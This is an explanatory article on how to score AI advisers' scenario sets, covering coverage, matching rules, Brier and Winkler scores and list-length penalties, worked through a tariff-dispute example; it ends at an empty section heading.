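# Scoring AI advisers on whether their scenarios cover what could happen

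## Why ask an AI adviser for several scenarios

An AI adviser is a language model, or a system built around one, that people consult before making a decision. Many of their questions are about the future, such as whether a supplier will stay in business through the year, how a court will rule, or how high a tariff will be when a contract comes up for renewal. The adviser can reply with the single development it rates most likely, or with a scenario set, which is a list of different ways things could go. Each scenario has to be specific enough to check later against the outcome, meaning what happened.

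These replies suit different questions. *Design sketches* (2026), a proposal by the research group Forethought for AI tools that help people see what is coming, separates forecasting ("what will probably happen?") from scenario planning ("what might happen, and what would drive different outcomes?"). For scenario planning, Forethought imagines a system in which a user describes a situation and a proposed action. The system simulates what follows hundreds of times, with a language model playing the people involved, and reports where the stories branch. Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible. It is less sure how such a tool would improve, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, whereas forecasts can be scored once their questions resolve.

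### Where scenario planning came from

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces scenario planning to the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up by the US Air Force, began to use it. RAND was studying nuclear war, which offered no past cases from which to calculate odds. It tried calculation anyway, and its first model of nuclear strategy recommended sending a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers with no bombs aboard, because the US lacked the fissile material to arm them (*A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020). Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, instead used invented case histories to supply what he called "ersatz experience".

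The oil company Shell took up Kahn's idea in the early 1970s. Wack (1985), who ran the planning division responsible, describes the experience in *Scenarios*. Shell had been planning six years ahead on the assumption that current trends would continue, although its own longer-term studies suggested that a sellers' market in oil was coming. It tried scenarios in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973. The first set had four internally consistent scenarios covering a wide range of futures, but top management could not use it. The next set, in September 1972, had six scenarios, and one group of them placed a disruption of oil supply in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Even so, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios, and wrote in hindsight that "six are far too many". This is a participant's account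 with no comparison company, so it is better evidence of how managers use scenarios than of how much scenarios help.

The planners meant managers to disbelieve half of the 1972 scenarios. One, which they called "three-miracles", required three extremely unlikely things to happen together, and they included it to show managers how much their optimism took for granted. Scoblic and Tetlock write that scenarios in this tradition "are not supposed to be predictive". A test that credits a scenario only when the outcome matches it will give the three-miracles scenario no credit, however useful it was to the managers. Anyone who wants an adviser mainly to challenge managers' assumptions needs a different test.

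### Four kinds of answer

An adviser can give a single forecast, a full probability distribution (a probability for every possible outcome), a set of scenarios without probabilities, or a set of scenarios with probabilities. Central banks have recently moved between the first three.

The Bank of Canada normally publishes one base-case projection. In April 2025, with US tariff policy changing from week to week, it presented two scenarios without probabilities instead. Its governor and senior deputy governor called point forecasts "of little use as a guide to anything" (Macklem and Rogers, *Release of the Monetary Policy Report*, 2025). In one scenario, negotiators remove most of the new tariffs and growth stalls before recovering moderately. In the other, a long global trade war puts Canada into recession for a year. Macklem and Rogers added that even these two "do not span the possible outcomes".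 By October the tariffs had settled enough for the Bank to return to a single projection (Bank of Canada, *Monetary Policy Report*, 2025).

The Bank of England used to publish fan charts, which come close to giving a full distribution by showing the most likely path for inflation or growth with bands of probability around it. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and told it to drop the charts. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, one of his reasons was that they "receive little attention from the public". The Bank's April 2026 report had three scenarios and no central forecast (Taylor 2026, *Central reservations*).

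The remaining kind attaches a probability to each scenario and usually reserves some probability for anything unlisted. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, proposes a similar procedure. Analysts break each scenario into observable signals, forecasters assign probabilities to precise questions about those signals, and the analysts incorporate the probabilities into the scenarios.

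### A tariff dispute with six outcomes

Suppose a firm imports machine parts and pays a 25% tariff on them because of a dispute between two governments. It asks an adviser how the dispute will stand in twelve months. Assume there are exactly six possible outcomes, only one of which can happen, and that we know their true probabilities, which we never would in a real case.

| Outcome in twelve months | True probability | Coverage of a list running from A to this row |
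|---|---|---|
| A: the tariff is still 25% | 0.40 | 40% |
| B: the tariff is lower, but above zero | 0.25 | 65% |
| C: the tariff is higher | 0.15 | 80% |
| D: the tariff is gone and trade is free | 0.10 | 90% |
| E: a quota has replaced the tariff | 0.06 | 96% |
| F: an import ban has replaced the tariff | 0.04 | 100% |

The best single forecast is A, and it is wrong 60% of the time. More skill would not change that, because the adviser in this case already knows everything that can be known. The middle column shows the full distribution. A scenario set might be "A, B or C" without probabilities, or "A 40%, B 25%, C 15%, anything else 20%" with them.

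Coverage is the share of questions on which the outcome matches at least one scenario in the set. If a firm asked many questions with the same spread of probabilities as this one and always received the three most likely outcomes, coverage would be 80%, the highest possible with three scenarios. Each additional scenario adds less coverage, with the second adding 25 percentage points and the sixth only 4.

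### Calibration and the Brier score

An adviser is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 40% of the events it gives a 40% chance occur. Political experts have often been poorly calibrated. In a study Tetlock published in 2005, events that experts had called 100% certain happened only 80% of the time.

It takes many answers to tell whether an adviser is calibrated. An adviser can also be calibrated while knowing very little. If tariff disputes in general ended in the proportions in the table, an adviser who gave those six numbers for every dispute would be perfectly calibrated without looking at any particular dispute.

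A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose an adviser correctly believes that A has a 0.40 probability of happening, and its penalty is the absolute difference between the probability it states and the result, counted as 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the adviser honestly states 0.40, its average penalty is 0.48 (0.60 four times in ten and 0.40 six times in ten). If it says A is impossible, its average penalty is only 0.40, so it scores better by lying.

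Squaring the gap cures this. The honest report now costs 0.24 on average and the false one still costs 0.40. The squared gap is the Brier score, and lower is better. For more than two outcomes, scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software library for evaluating forecasts, defines it as the sum of the squared gaps over all the outcomes:

Brier score = Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

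Here qᵢ is the probability the adviser states for outcome i, and yᵢ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest. Scores in this version range from 0 to 2, while scores in the version for yes-or-no questions range from 0 to 1, so the two aren't directly comparable.

In the tariff case the honest distribution scores 0.46 if A happens and 1.18 if F does, and averages 0.74. An adviser who puts everything on A scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, for an average of 1.20. One who spreads its probability evenly over the six averages 0.83. The reason honesty wins shows up when the average is written out, with pᵢ for the true probabilities:

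average score = (1 − Σ pᵢ²) + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

The first part, 0.74 here, comes from the dispute's unpredictability, and no adviser can reduce it. The second part measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they agree. A score of 0.74 is therefore the best possible on this question but could be very poor on an easier one, so advisers should be compared on the same questions.

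### Whether a good distribution makes the list unnecessary

A forecaster might object that the scenario set is less useful than the six probabilities. The firm can use the probabilities to find the best single answer, the best list of three and the 20% chance that none of those three happens. It can also take costs into account. Suppose an import ban has a 4% chance of happening and would cost the firm $10 million, and a $300,000 stockpile would prevent that loss. The expected loss is $400,000, so the stockpile is worth buying. The list "A, B or C" has the highest coverage of any three items, but it leaves out the import ban, which the firm ought to prepare for. The firm also can't work out the probabilities from the list alone.

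Stories also mislead people, because each added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. Scoblic and Tetlock describe how people confuse plausibility with probability. For example, people may rate a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

This objection is right when somebody has already listed the possible outcomes and the adviser's probabilities are good. A scenario set is then only a summary of the distribution. Summaries are still useful, because a firm can make real preparations for two or three cases but seldom for six, and the examples of Wack's managers and the public that ignored the fan charts suggest that readers don't do the summarising themselves. But that is a matter of presentation, and a few lines of code could reduce a distribution to its three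 most likely outcomes.

Questions about the future seldom come with a list of possible outcomes. *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (Chang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies questions where a model has to write its own answer, and contrasts "pinpoint" forecasting of one outcome with "scatter" forecasting of many. In one test, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, produced ten hypotheses at a time in sixteen rounds. At least one of the 160 hypotheses was correct on only about a quarter of the questions. On the rest, no assignment of probabilities to the hypotheses would have helped, because the actual outcome wasn't among them. Current models are far stronger, so the figure is no guide to how they would do, but it does show that an answer can fail in this way.

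The same thing happens to people with good data. Wack reproduces a major, well-respected oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand. The company gave a range instead of a single line, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. Scoblic and Tetlock, who think highly of forecasting, concede that it works only on questions that pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that an all-knowing seer could answer them without asking what they meant. The question of how far China will threaten US interests over the coming decades fails this test. Somebody has to break it into possibilities first, just as somebody has to think of a quota before anyone can give it a 6% probability. An adviser can, and probably should, reserve some probability for "anything else", but even if that number is perfectly calibrated, the firm still won't know what to prepare for.

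### What can go wrong with a set

If a scenario set is valuable because it identifies what could happen, a score has to penalize missing outcomes, redundant scenarios and padding.

Missing outcomes are the most obvious problem. An adviser that favors dramatic scenarios might offer the firm C, E and F (a higher tariff, a quota, a ban) and never mention that the tariff could stay where it is. That list covers 25%, less than A alone.

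Redundancy is harder to see, because a redundant list can look thorough. An adviser might list three scenarios in which the tariff stays at 25%, one because talks stall, one because an election delays them, and one because a court upholds the tariff. All three are outcome A, so the coverage is 40%. The causes may matter for other reasons, but the firm believes it has prepared for three outcomes when it has prepared for only one.

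Padding means adding or broadening scenarios to avoid a miss, even though the changes don't help the person being advised. Listing all six outcomes brings coverage to 100%, and so does the single scenario "the tariff changes or it doesn't". Padding can also be unintentional. Scoblic and Tetlock discuss four futures that RAND drew up for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. They ask how a set that covers everything from rise to fall can help anyone make policy.

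## Deciding when a scenario has come true

The 80% coverage of the list "A, B or C" assumes that everyone can see which outcome occurred, which is rarely true of real disputes. Suppose that after twelve months the two governments have cut the tariff on machine parts to 20% and have also capped imports of one type of part. The scenario "the tariff is lower" could count as a hit, and so could "a quota". A matching rule is the procedure for deciding such cases, and every score depends on it.

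### Settling the question in advance

The people running the test can avoid much of the trouble by writing down a few choices, including the time window, before the adviser answers. Almost any tariff will fall eventually, so "the tariff falls" needs a deadline before it can be judged wrong. *OpenEP* (Guan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a set of forecasting questions about news events, allows 15 days, somewhat longer than public attention to a news topic usually lasts. The importer would allow twelve months, but it also has to say whether only the last day counts. If the tariff goes up in March and is back at 25% by December, the outcome is A if only the last day counts and C if the whole year does.

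The level of detail matters just as much, because a finer description of the outcome is harder to match. Guan and colleagues asked models when an event would occur and offered three five-day periods, plus the option that it would not occur in the window. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, chose correctly about 45% of the time at best. When they divided the same 15 days into five periods, that fell to 25%. Similarly, if the firm in the tariff case split outcome B, a lower tariff, into five bands, each with a 5% chance, the best list of three would become A, C and D. Coverage would fall from 80% to 65%, although the adviser knew as much as before. It makes sense to separate two outcomes, such as a 10% tariff and a 20% tariff, only if the firm would prepare for them differently.

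Scenarios must exclude one another if their probabilities are meant to add up to 100%, since otherwise one outcome could make two of them true. Scenarios without probabilities may overlap, though an overlap wastes a place on the list. In both cases, the importer still needs a rule for classifying mixed outcomes. The rule might be that the tariff rate determines the outcome as long as any tariff remains, so the 20% tariff with a cap on one type of part would count as B.

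### Partial matches and several true outcomes

A scenario may be a paragraph long and only partly right. Guan and colleagues' accuracy score gives a prediction full credit if it matches at least one aspect of what happened, which favors long answers. If a scenario makes five independent claims, each with a 30% chance of being true, at least one will be true 83% of the time. All five will be true only about 0.2% of the time, so requiring every claim to be true would penalize detail just as heavily. A workable compromise is to require that the main claim (where the tariff stands) be true and to report separately what share of the other details were right. Guan and colleagues report something similar to this share as a "completeness" score.

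Broad questions have the opposite problem, because many different outcomes come true. Chang and colleagues gave their language-model judge a list of true outcomes for each question and told it to accept a set of predictions that contained any of them. One question asked what would come of talks between Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, and Vladimir Putin in July 2024. One of the three listed outcomes was that Orbán met Putin. The background supplied with the question already mentioned the planned meeting, so an adviser could have scored a hit just by predicting that it would happen. Whoever prepares the list should delete any outcome that the question gives away, and should report what share of the remaining outcomes the scenarios matched as well as whether they matched any.

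The list of recorded outcomes may also be too short. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) noticed that some correct predictions were missing from the recorded outcomes in *OpenForecast*, a much larger dataset of the same kind. Their evaluation method therefore splits each answer into single claims and compares them with the recorded outcomes. It then searches the web for evidence on the unmatched claims, and marks a claim wrong only if that search also fails to support it.

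### How researchers build and resolve question sets

OpenEP is the existing dataset closest to a live test. In the summer of 2024, Guan and colleagues took each day's leading topics from Google News and from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. GPT-4 wrote questions about them from seven angles, including where an event would take place, what its impact would be and how the people involved would respond. Models answered on the same day. After the 15 days, GPT-4 ranked news reports by how likely they were to contain the outcome, and two researchers picked out the relevant passages. The researchers discussed their disagreements and threw out whatever they couldn't settle. This slow process produced 983 questions.

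OpenForecast is larger but less carefully built. Wang and colleagues had language models turn Wikipedia articles and linked news into dated timelines of simple events. They then picked a date on each timeline, used what came before it as background and treated what came after as the answer. The dataset covers more than 43,000 complex events, such as wars, elections and disasters, going back to 1950. Human checkers gave the timelines an average quality score of 94%. But a model may have read about any event that predates its training, so only the recent part of such a dataset can test forecasting.

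*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest requirements for a question. Each question includes background, a source of truth, a resolution date and an answer format. One question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Its source of truth is the parliament's official announcement, and the answer must be a full name. Because news reports can appear late, the resolution date is never later than the date of the article that supplied the answer.

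Few questions meet these requirements. A language model wrote 744,963 candidates from 248,321 news articles, and another model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. The researchers then kept one question per article and removed questions that had numerical answers, concerned older events or revealed their own answers. This left 52,183 questions, or 7% of the candidates. For the final test, they started with 1,000 new questions from other news outlets. They dropped those that a model with web search could not answer, checked the dates, read the rest themselves and kept 302.

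This filtering makes the grading dependable, but it also changes what the test measures. About 45% of the answers in the training set are people's names and another 20% are places. Chandak and colleagues leave out long forecasts, which would include scenarios, because "it is unclear how to grade these". Someone testing an adviser on trade disputes could borrow their question format, and would probably do best to follow OpenEP in asking before the event and having people confirm the outcome.

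### Human judges

The most trusted matching rule is to have people compare the scenario with a description of what happened and decide whether the two match. Automatic rules are checked against these human judgments. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) graded 800 exam answers that models had given in their own words. Although the graders had the correct answer in front of them and used web search and calculators, they took more than a minute per answer on average and sometimes disagreed.

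Scenarios are harder to grade than exam answers. Wang and colleagues split the forecasts from nine models into single claims, which gave their human graders about 9,000 to check. Graders who know how events turned out may also read a loosely worded scenario generously, especially if it comes from an adviser they favor, so they shouldn't know which adviser wrote each scenario.

### Similarity of text embeddings

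An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The matching rule computes the cosine similarity of the scenario and the outcome, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and declares a match above a chosen threshold. This is fast, cheap and repeatable. The trouble is the threshold. Chang and colleagues scored the answers of one small model to 456 questions, with 160 hypotheses per question, under several versions of the rule and also with a language-model judge:

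| Matching rule | Questions with at least one match |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 embeddings, similarity above 0.7 | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 embeddings, above 0.8 | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 embeddings, above 0.9 | 9.9% |
| MiniLM embeddings, above 0.8 | 18.6% |
| Gemma embeddings, above 0.8 | 64.0% |
| Language model as judge | 30.3% |

The same model can score very well or very badly depending on the row, and the embedding rule does not always rank models in the same order as the judge. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a sentence-similarity score to decide which answers are correct. When they repeated their tests at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the measured coverage changed, and so did the lowest error rate that any set could reach.

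Similarity can produce both false matches and missed matches. "The government raises the tariff" and "the government cuts the tariff" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so they may pass as a match. A correct scenario in unusual words may fail. Few studies have compared this rule with human graders. In the closest one, Wang and colleagues tested a small model that recognizes equivalent sentences, with web search added. Where it differed widely from the human graders, 92% of its errors were missed matches. A similarity threshold is acceptable for a rough first sort, but a coverage figure based on one means little until someone has checked the threshold against human decisions on the same kind of question.

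### A language model as judge

The remaining rule is to give a language model the question, the scenario and the outcome, and ask whether the scenario matches. The judge needs to see the outcome, as Chandak and colleagues showed on mathematics problems. They used a measure of agreement that is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model several hundred times smaller scored 0.97 with the correct answer. On the exam questions, recent models that had the correct answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Without it, more than 80% of leading models' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

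The same team used this method for its forecasting questions. Two different matching models agreed on about 97% of the answers, and a manual check found them right at least 95% of the time. Those answers are mostly names and places, though, and the results for longer forecasts are less encouraging. Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts rate 50 predictions for qualities such as completeness and specificity, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only about 0.45. Wang and colleagues used a small Llama model as a judge, and it tended to accept predictions too easily. In just over half of the cases where it differed widely from people, it had accepted predictions that were merely plausible or pessimistic. These judges date from 2024, and Chandak and colleagues found that matching has become reliable only with recent models, so a current judge should do considerably better.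 It still needs to be checked against people on full-length scenarios, because the good results for short answers may not hold there.

A small error rate matters more for a list than for a single answer, because every scenario is another chance for a false match. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of the scenarios that don't match, and its errors are independent. If all the scenarios in a set are wrong, a set of three will get credit 14% of the time and a set of ten 40% of the time. With 160 hypotheses, a judge with a 1% error rate would give credit on 80% of the questions that the adviser had missed completely. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower these figures, but a lenient judge always helps long lists most. A person can review the matches that the judge accepts, which takes little effort and is likely to catch most of its errors.

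### Vague scenarios and the false-match test

Vagueness would still be a problem with a perfect judge. In the tariff example, the scenario "tensions continue in some form" is true of every outcome except free trade, so it has a 90% chance of matching. That is higher than the 80% chance for the list "A, B or C", and it takes up only one place. The scenario is in effect a list of five outcomes written as one sentence, and the firm can't tell from it which of them to prepare for.

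Guan and colleagues found answers like this in their data and call them underspecified. When asked about reactions to Chang'e-6, the Chinese mission that brought back samples from the far side of the Moon, a model predicted "widespread attention and positive reactions internationally". Guan and colleagues have GPT-4 rate specificity from 1 to 5, but such a rating is only an impression. Chandak and colleagues say they did not test whether their matching models would wrongly accept vague answers, or several answers given at once.

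Matching each scenario against a bank of outcomes that did not happen measures its breadth more directly. The share of these outcomes that a scenario matches is its false-match rate. Suppose the tariff ends the year at 20%, and the bank holds 50 alternatives, such as a 35% tariff, a total ban or a return to free trade. The scenario "a partial deal brings the tariff down to between 15% and 20%" matches the actual outcome and 2 of the alternatives, for a false-match rate of 4%. "Tensions continue in some form" also matches the actual outcome, but it matches 35 of the alternatives, for a rate of 70%.

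The false-match rate of a whole set is the share of alternatives that at least one scenario matches, and it should be reported next to coverage. If three specific scenarios match 2, 3 and 4 alternatives with no overlap, the set's rate is 18%, still far below that of the single vague sentence.

The result of a false-match test depends on which false outcomes are in the bank. Absurd ones, such as a 900% tariff, make every scenario look precise, while slight variations on the true outcome make good scenarios look vague. Wang and colleagues had a language model write false outcomes for multiple-choice questions by changing details of a real event or reversing it. They discarded about 7% because they might really have happened, and a false-match test needs the same filter. Invented outcomes can also differ from real ones in ways that have nothing to do with the question. Chandak and colleagues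 trained a small model to pick the right answer on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark for which GPT-4 Turbo had written many of the wrong options. Without seeing the questions, it was right 41% of the time, when guessing would have given 10%. It therefore seems wise to include real outcomes of similar disputes in the bank, finish it before the adviser answers, and keep it secret.

Fifty alternatives give only a rough estimate. If they are a random sample of the possibilities, 2 matches are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 14%, and 35 matches with a rate of about 56% to 81%. This is precise enough to distinguish these two scenarios but not to rank two with similar rates. The false-match rate also differs from the probability that a scenario will come true. "The tariff is still 25%" matches only one of the six outcomes in the example but has a 40% chance of coming true.

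A high rate may also come from a lenient judge, so a person should read some of the 35 matches. If tensions do continue in most of those alternatives, the scenario is too vague. If they don't, the judge is too lenient, and its coverage figures are too high as well.

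## Scoring a list of scenarios without probabilities

The simplest way to score a list is by coverage alone, giving it one point if it includes what happened and zero if it doesn't. Adding a scenario never lowers this score, so in the tariff dispute an adviser does best by listing all six outcomes. A useful score therefore has to penalize longer lists. There are several ways to do this, and the same well-informed adviser would give quite different lists depending on which one is used.

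### A fixed charge for each scenario

The most direct repair is to give one point for a hit and deduct a list cost, c, for every scenario on the list, whether or not the list hits. If pᵢ is the true probability of outcome i, then

expected score = Σ pᵢ − c × (number of scenarios) = Σ (pᵢ − c)

where both sums run over the listed outcomes only. Each scenario contributes pᵢ − c, whatever else is on the list. The adviser does best by listing every outcome with a probability above c and no others. If a probability exactly equals c, listing the outcome makes no difference.

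With c = 0.08, the tariff outcomes A to D contribute 0.32, 0.17, 0.07 and 0.02, for a score of 0.58. Adding E, whose probability is only 0.06, would lower the score to 0.56. With c = 0.12, adding D would also lower the score, so the best list is A to C, which scores 0.44. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods that answer with several categories instead of one, traces this rule to papers that Ha published in 1996 and 1997.

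The penalty for each listed scenario also discourages redundancy. An adviser that gives three versions of "the tariff is still 25%" scores 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16, half of what it would score by giving one. But the penalty doesn't discourage vagueness. The scenario "tensions continue in some form" is true of five outcomes, so it scores 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82, more than the best honest list. Subtracting 0.08 for each of the five outcomes would lower its score to 0.50. The tester therefore has to fix the possible outcomes beforehand or find another way to penalize breadth, such as using the false-match rate.

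If the firm knows its costs, it can calculate c from them. Suppose it would spend $80,000 to prepare for any one scenario, and being prepared would save it $1 million if that scenario came true. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability is above 80,000/1,000,000, so c should be 0.08. Costs often differ between scenarios. The stockpile against an import ban costs only 3% of the loss it would prevent, so the ban belongs on the list even at a probability of 4%. To allow for such differences, the score can be calculated in dollars, adding the loss prevented for each hit and subtracting the cost of preparation for each listed scenario. The adviser needs to know these figures before it answers.

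Chzhen and colleagues warn that c is hard to choose without such figures, because the tester can't tell from its value how long the lists will be or how often they will miss the actual outcome. The tester can try several values on past questions and look at the resulting lists.

The reward for getting the list exactly right is small. At c = 0.08, an adviser loses only 0.02 per question by leaving out D. If every question resembled the tariff dispute, the difference in score between listing A to D and listing A to C would take about 900 questions to reach twice its standard error. An adviser that expects blame for a miss but not for a long list could ignore such a small penalty and include outcomes with probabilities well below c, a problem discussed in the later section on padding.

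### Credit that shrinks as the list grows

Other rules give no penalty for a miss but award fewer points for a hit when the list is longer. The simplest awards 1/size, so a correct single answer earns a full point, a hit with two scenarios earns half a point and a hit with three earns a third. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this rule from a betting game in which the bookmaker accepts bets only on single outcomes. A bettor who has narrowed the possibilities to k outcomes, and cannot rank them, can pick one of the k at random. If the true outcome is among them, this wins 1/k of the time however likely each outcome is, and no other strategy guarantees as much. The bookmaker therefore has no reason to pay more than 1/k for the list, and the bettor has no reason to accept less.

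Under this rule, listing a second scenario never raises the expected score, because that score is the average of the listed probabilities and an average can't exceed its largest member. In the tariff case, A alone has an expected score of 0.40, A and B together have 0.325, and adding more scenarios lowers it further. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019) prove in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* that if a hit on any list of two or more answers scores less than 1/size, the only best choice is to list the single most likely answer. They call such rules "practically pointless", and they think the same of 1/size itself.

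Zaffalon and colleagues describe two physicians to show what the rule leaves out. One always names every possible disease, and the other names a single disease at random. Both get the same average score, but only the first admits to knowing nothing. Most people would value that honesty, to a degree that depends on how much they dislike risk. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore let the user raise the credit above 0.5 when a list of two items includes the right one. They suggest a value between 0.6 and 0.8 and use 0.65 in their experiments.

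The common versions of this idea are u65 and u80, which pay 0.65 and 0.80 for a hit with two scenarios. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, write the whole family as one formula:

credit for a hit with s scenarios = (α + (1 − α)/s) / s

Setting α to 1 gives the 1/size rule, 1.6 gives u65 and 2.2 gives u80. A list of three scenarios that includes the actual outcome scores 0.47 under u65 and 0.60 under u80. The list with the highest expected score always consists of the most likely outcomes, so an adviser can find it by adding outcomes from most to least likely and stopping when the next one would lower the expected score.

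This table shows the expected score of each list in the tariff dispute, with the best in each column in bold:

| List | Coverage | List cost 0.08 | List cost 0.12 | 1/size | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | **0.40** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A, B | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.325 | **0.4225** | **0.52** |
| A to C | 0.80 | 0.56 | **0.44** | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| A to D | 0.90 | **0.58** | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
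| A to E | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| A to F | **1.00** | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The columns use different scales, so a 0.58 under one rule can't be compared with a 0.52 under another. The important result is which list ranks first in each column.

Even under u80, the more generous of the two utilities, the best list has only two scenarios. Adding a third reduces the credit for hits on the first two, so C would need a probability of about 22% to be worth adding. Under a list cost, C's probability only has to exceed c. The list cost is therefore better for a firm that wants to hear about less likely outcomes.

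The comparison reverses when nobody knows anything about which outcome will occur. Suppose a question has twenty equally likely outcomes. Under u65, the best answer is to list all twenty, which has an expected score of 0.079, against 0.05 for any single one. With a list cost of 0.08, the best answer is an empty list. That is sensible if the firm shouldn't spend money on any 5% possibility, but it looks like a refusal to answer. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) addresses the same problem in automatic classifiers. It suggests either replacing an empty list with the best single answer or gradually lowering the probability thresholds until no list is empty.

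### Asking for a fixed number

A tester can also avoid the trade-off by asking for exactly three scenarios. Coverage is then a good score, because the adviser can't raise it by adding more scenarios, and the best list is the three most likely outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues point out that the adviser doesn't need accurate probabilities if it ranks the outcomes correctly. The contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, worked this way and allowed five guesses per picture.

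But questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the firm also asks whether a port will reopen on schedule, and the three possible outcomes have probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%. If the adviser gives three scenarios for each question, it uses six, and average coverage is 90%. If it gives four for the tariff and one for the port, it uses only five, and average coverage rises to 92.5%.

Sadinle and colleagues prove in general that, to reach a given coverage across all questions with the fewest scenarios on average, an adviser should list every outcome whose probability is above one common threshold. A fixed penalty c for each listed scenario leads to the same lists, so a tester who wants 90% coverage overall can look for the value of c that produces it.

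A fixed number of scenarios still makes sense when the limit is real, for example when a board has time to discuss only three.

### How much caution each rule rewards

These rules are easiest to compare when the adviser has narrowed the question to two outcomes and must decide whether to name both or only the more likely one.

| Rule | When naming both scores better |
|---|---|
| Coverage alone | always |
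| List cost 0.08 | unless the likelier outcome has a probability of 92% or more |
| u80 | unless it has 80% or more |
| u65 | unless it has 65% or more |
| 1/size | never |
| Fixed number | the tester has already decided |

The 1/size rule is risk-neutral, since it treats a certain half point as equal to a coin toss for a full point. The other two utilities are risk-averse. Under u65, a certain hit with two scenarios is worth as much as a 65% chance of a correct single answer. A length penalty is also neutral in a way, because it simply adds up hits and penalties. It leads to longer lists when the penalty per scenario is small, and a firm that could not survive a particular loss would have to give that outcome extra weight. Scoring coverage alone accepts a list of any length if it prevents a miss.

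The amount of credit given for a correct answer that lists several possibilities can decide which adviser wins. Zaffalon and colleagues compared two classifiers on a standard dataset with two categories. One always gave a single answer, and the other gave both categories when it was unsure. On the cases where the cautious classifier gave both, the single-answer classifier was right between 59% and 65% of the time, depending on the amount of training data. The cautious classifier came out slightly ahead when giving both categories scored 0.65, and would have come out slightly behind at 0.60. A tester should therefore set the credit before seeing any results.

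The right amount of caution also depends on how many decisions the user faces. A patient cares about one diagnosis, while a trader who makes many deals a day can accept a loss on any one of them. In the same paper, a calculation with a standard risk-averse utility shows that as the number of questions increases, the advantage of naming everything over guessing at random first grows and then shrinks toward zero. u80 therefore suits a rare, large decision better than hundreds of small ones.

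### Numbers and the Winkler score

If the answer is a number, such as the tariff rate in twelve months, the adviser can give a range instead of a list. The usual score for a range is the interval score that Winkler published in 1972. It starts with the width of the range and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower is better:

score = width + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if it is outside)

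Here α is the probability that the range is meant to leave out. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, and each point by which the outcome misses the range adds 10 to the score. Suppose the adviser gives an 80% range of 10% to 30% for the tariff. If the tariff is 22%, the score is 20, the width of the range. If the tariff is 35%, it is 5 points above the range, so the score is 20 + 10 × 5 = 70.

The reasoning behind the penalty resembles that behind the list cost. Raising the upper end by one point adds 1 to the score for certain and saves 10 if the outcome lies above the range, so it is worth doing if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. The same applies at the lower end, so an honest adviser leaves a 10% chance on each side, which makes the range "equal-tailed". *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that many other scores reward this range too, but Winkler's is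 essentially the only one that also treats both ends alike and stays the same when all the numbers shift by an equal amount. Several large forecasting competitions and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub have used versions of it.

The score depends on the unit of measurement, so a tester shouldn't average a tariff in percentage points with a shipping cost in dollars. It also works poorly when only a few values are possible. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The 80% ranges 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 and 0–3 all have an expected score of 3, although their coverage varies from 80% to 100%. A range also has to include every value between its ends. If the tariff will either stay at 25% or disappear, a range of 0% to 25% includes many rates that nobody expects, so a list of two scenarios is more useful.

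### Targets that no score can reward

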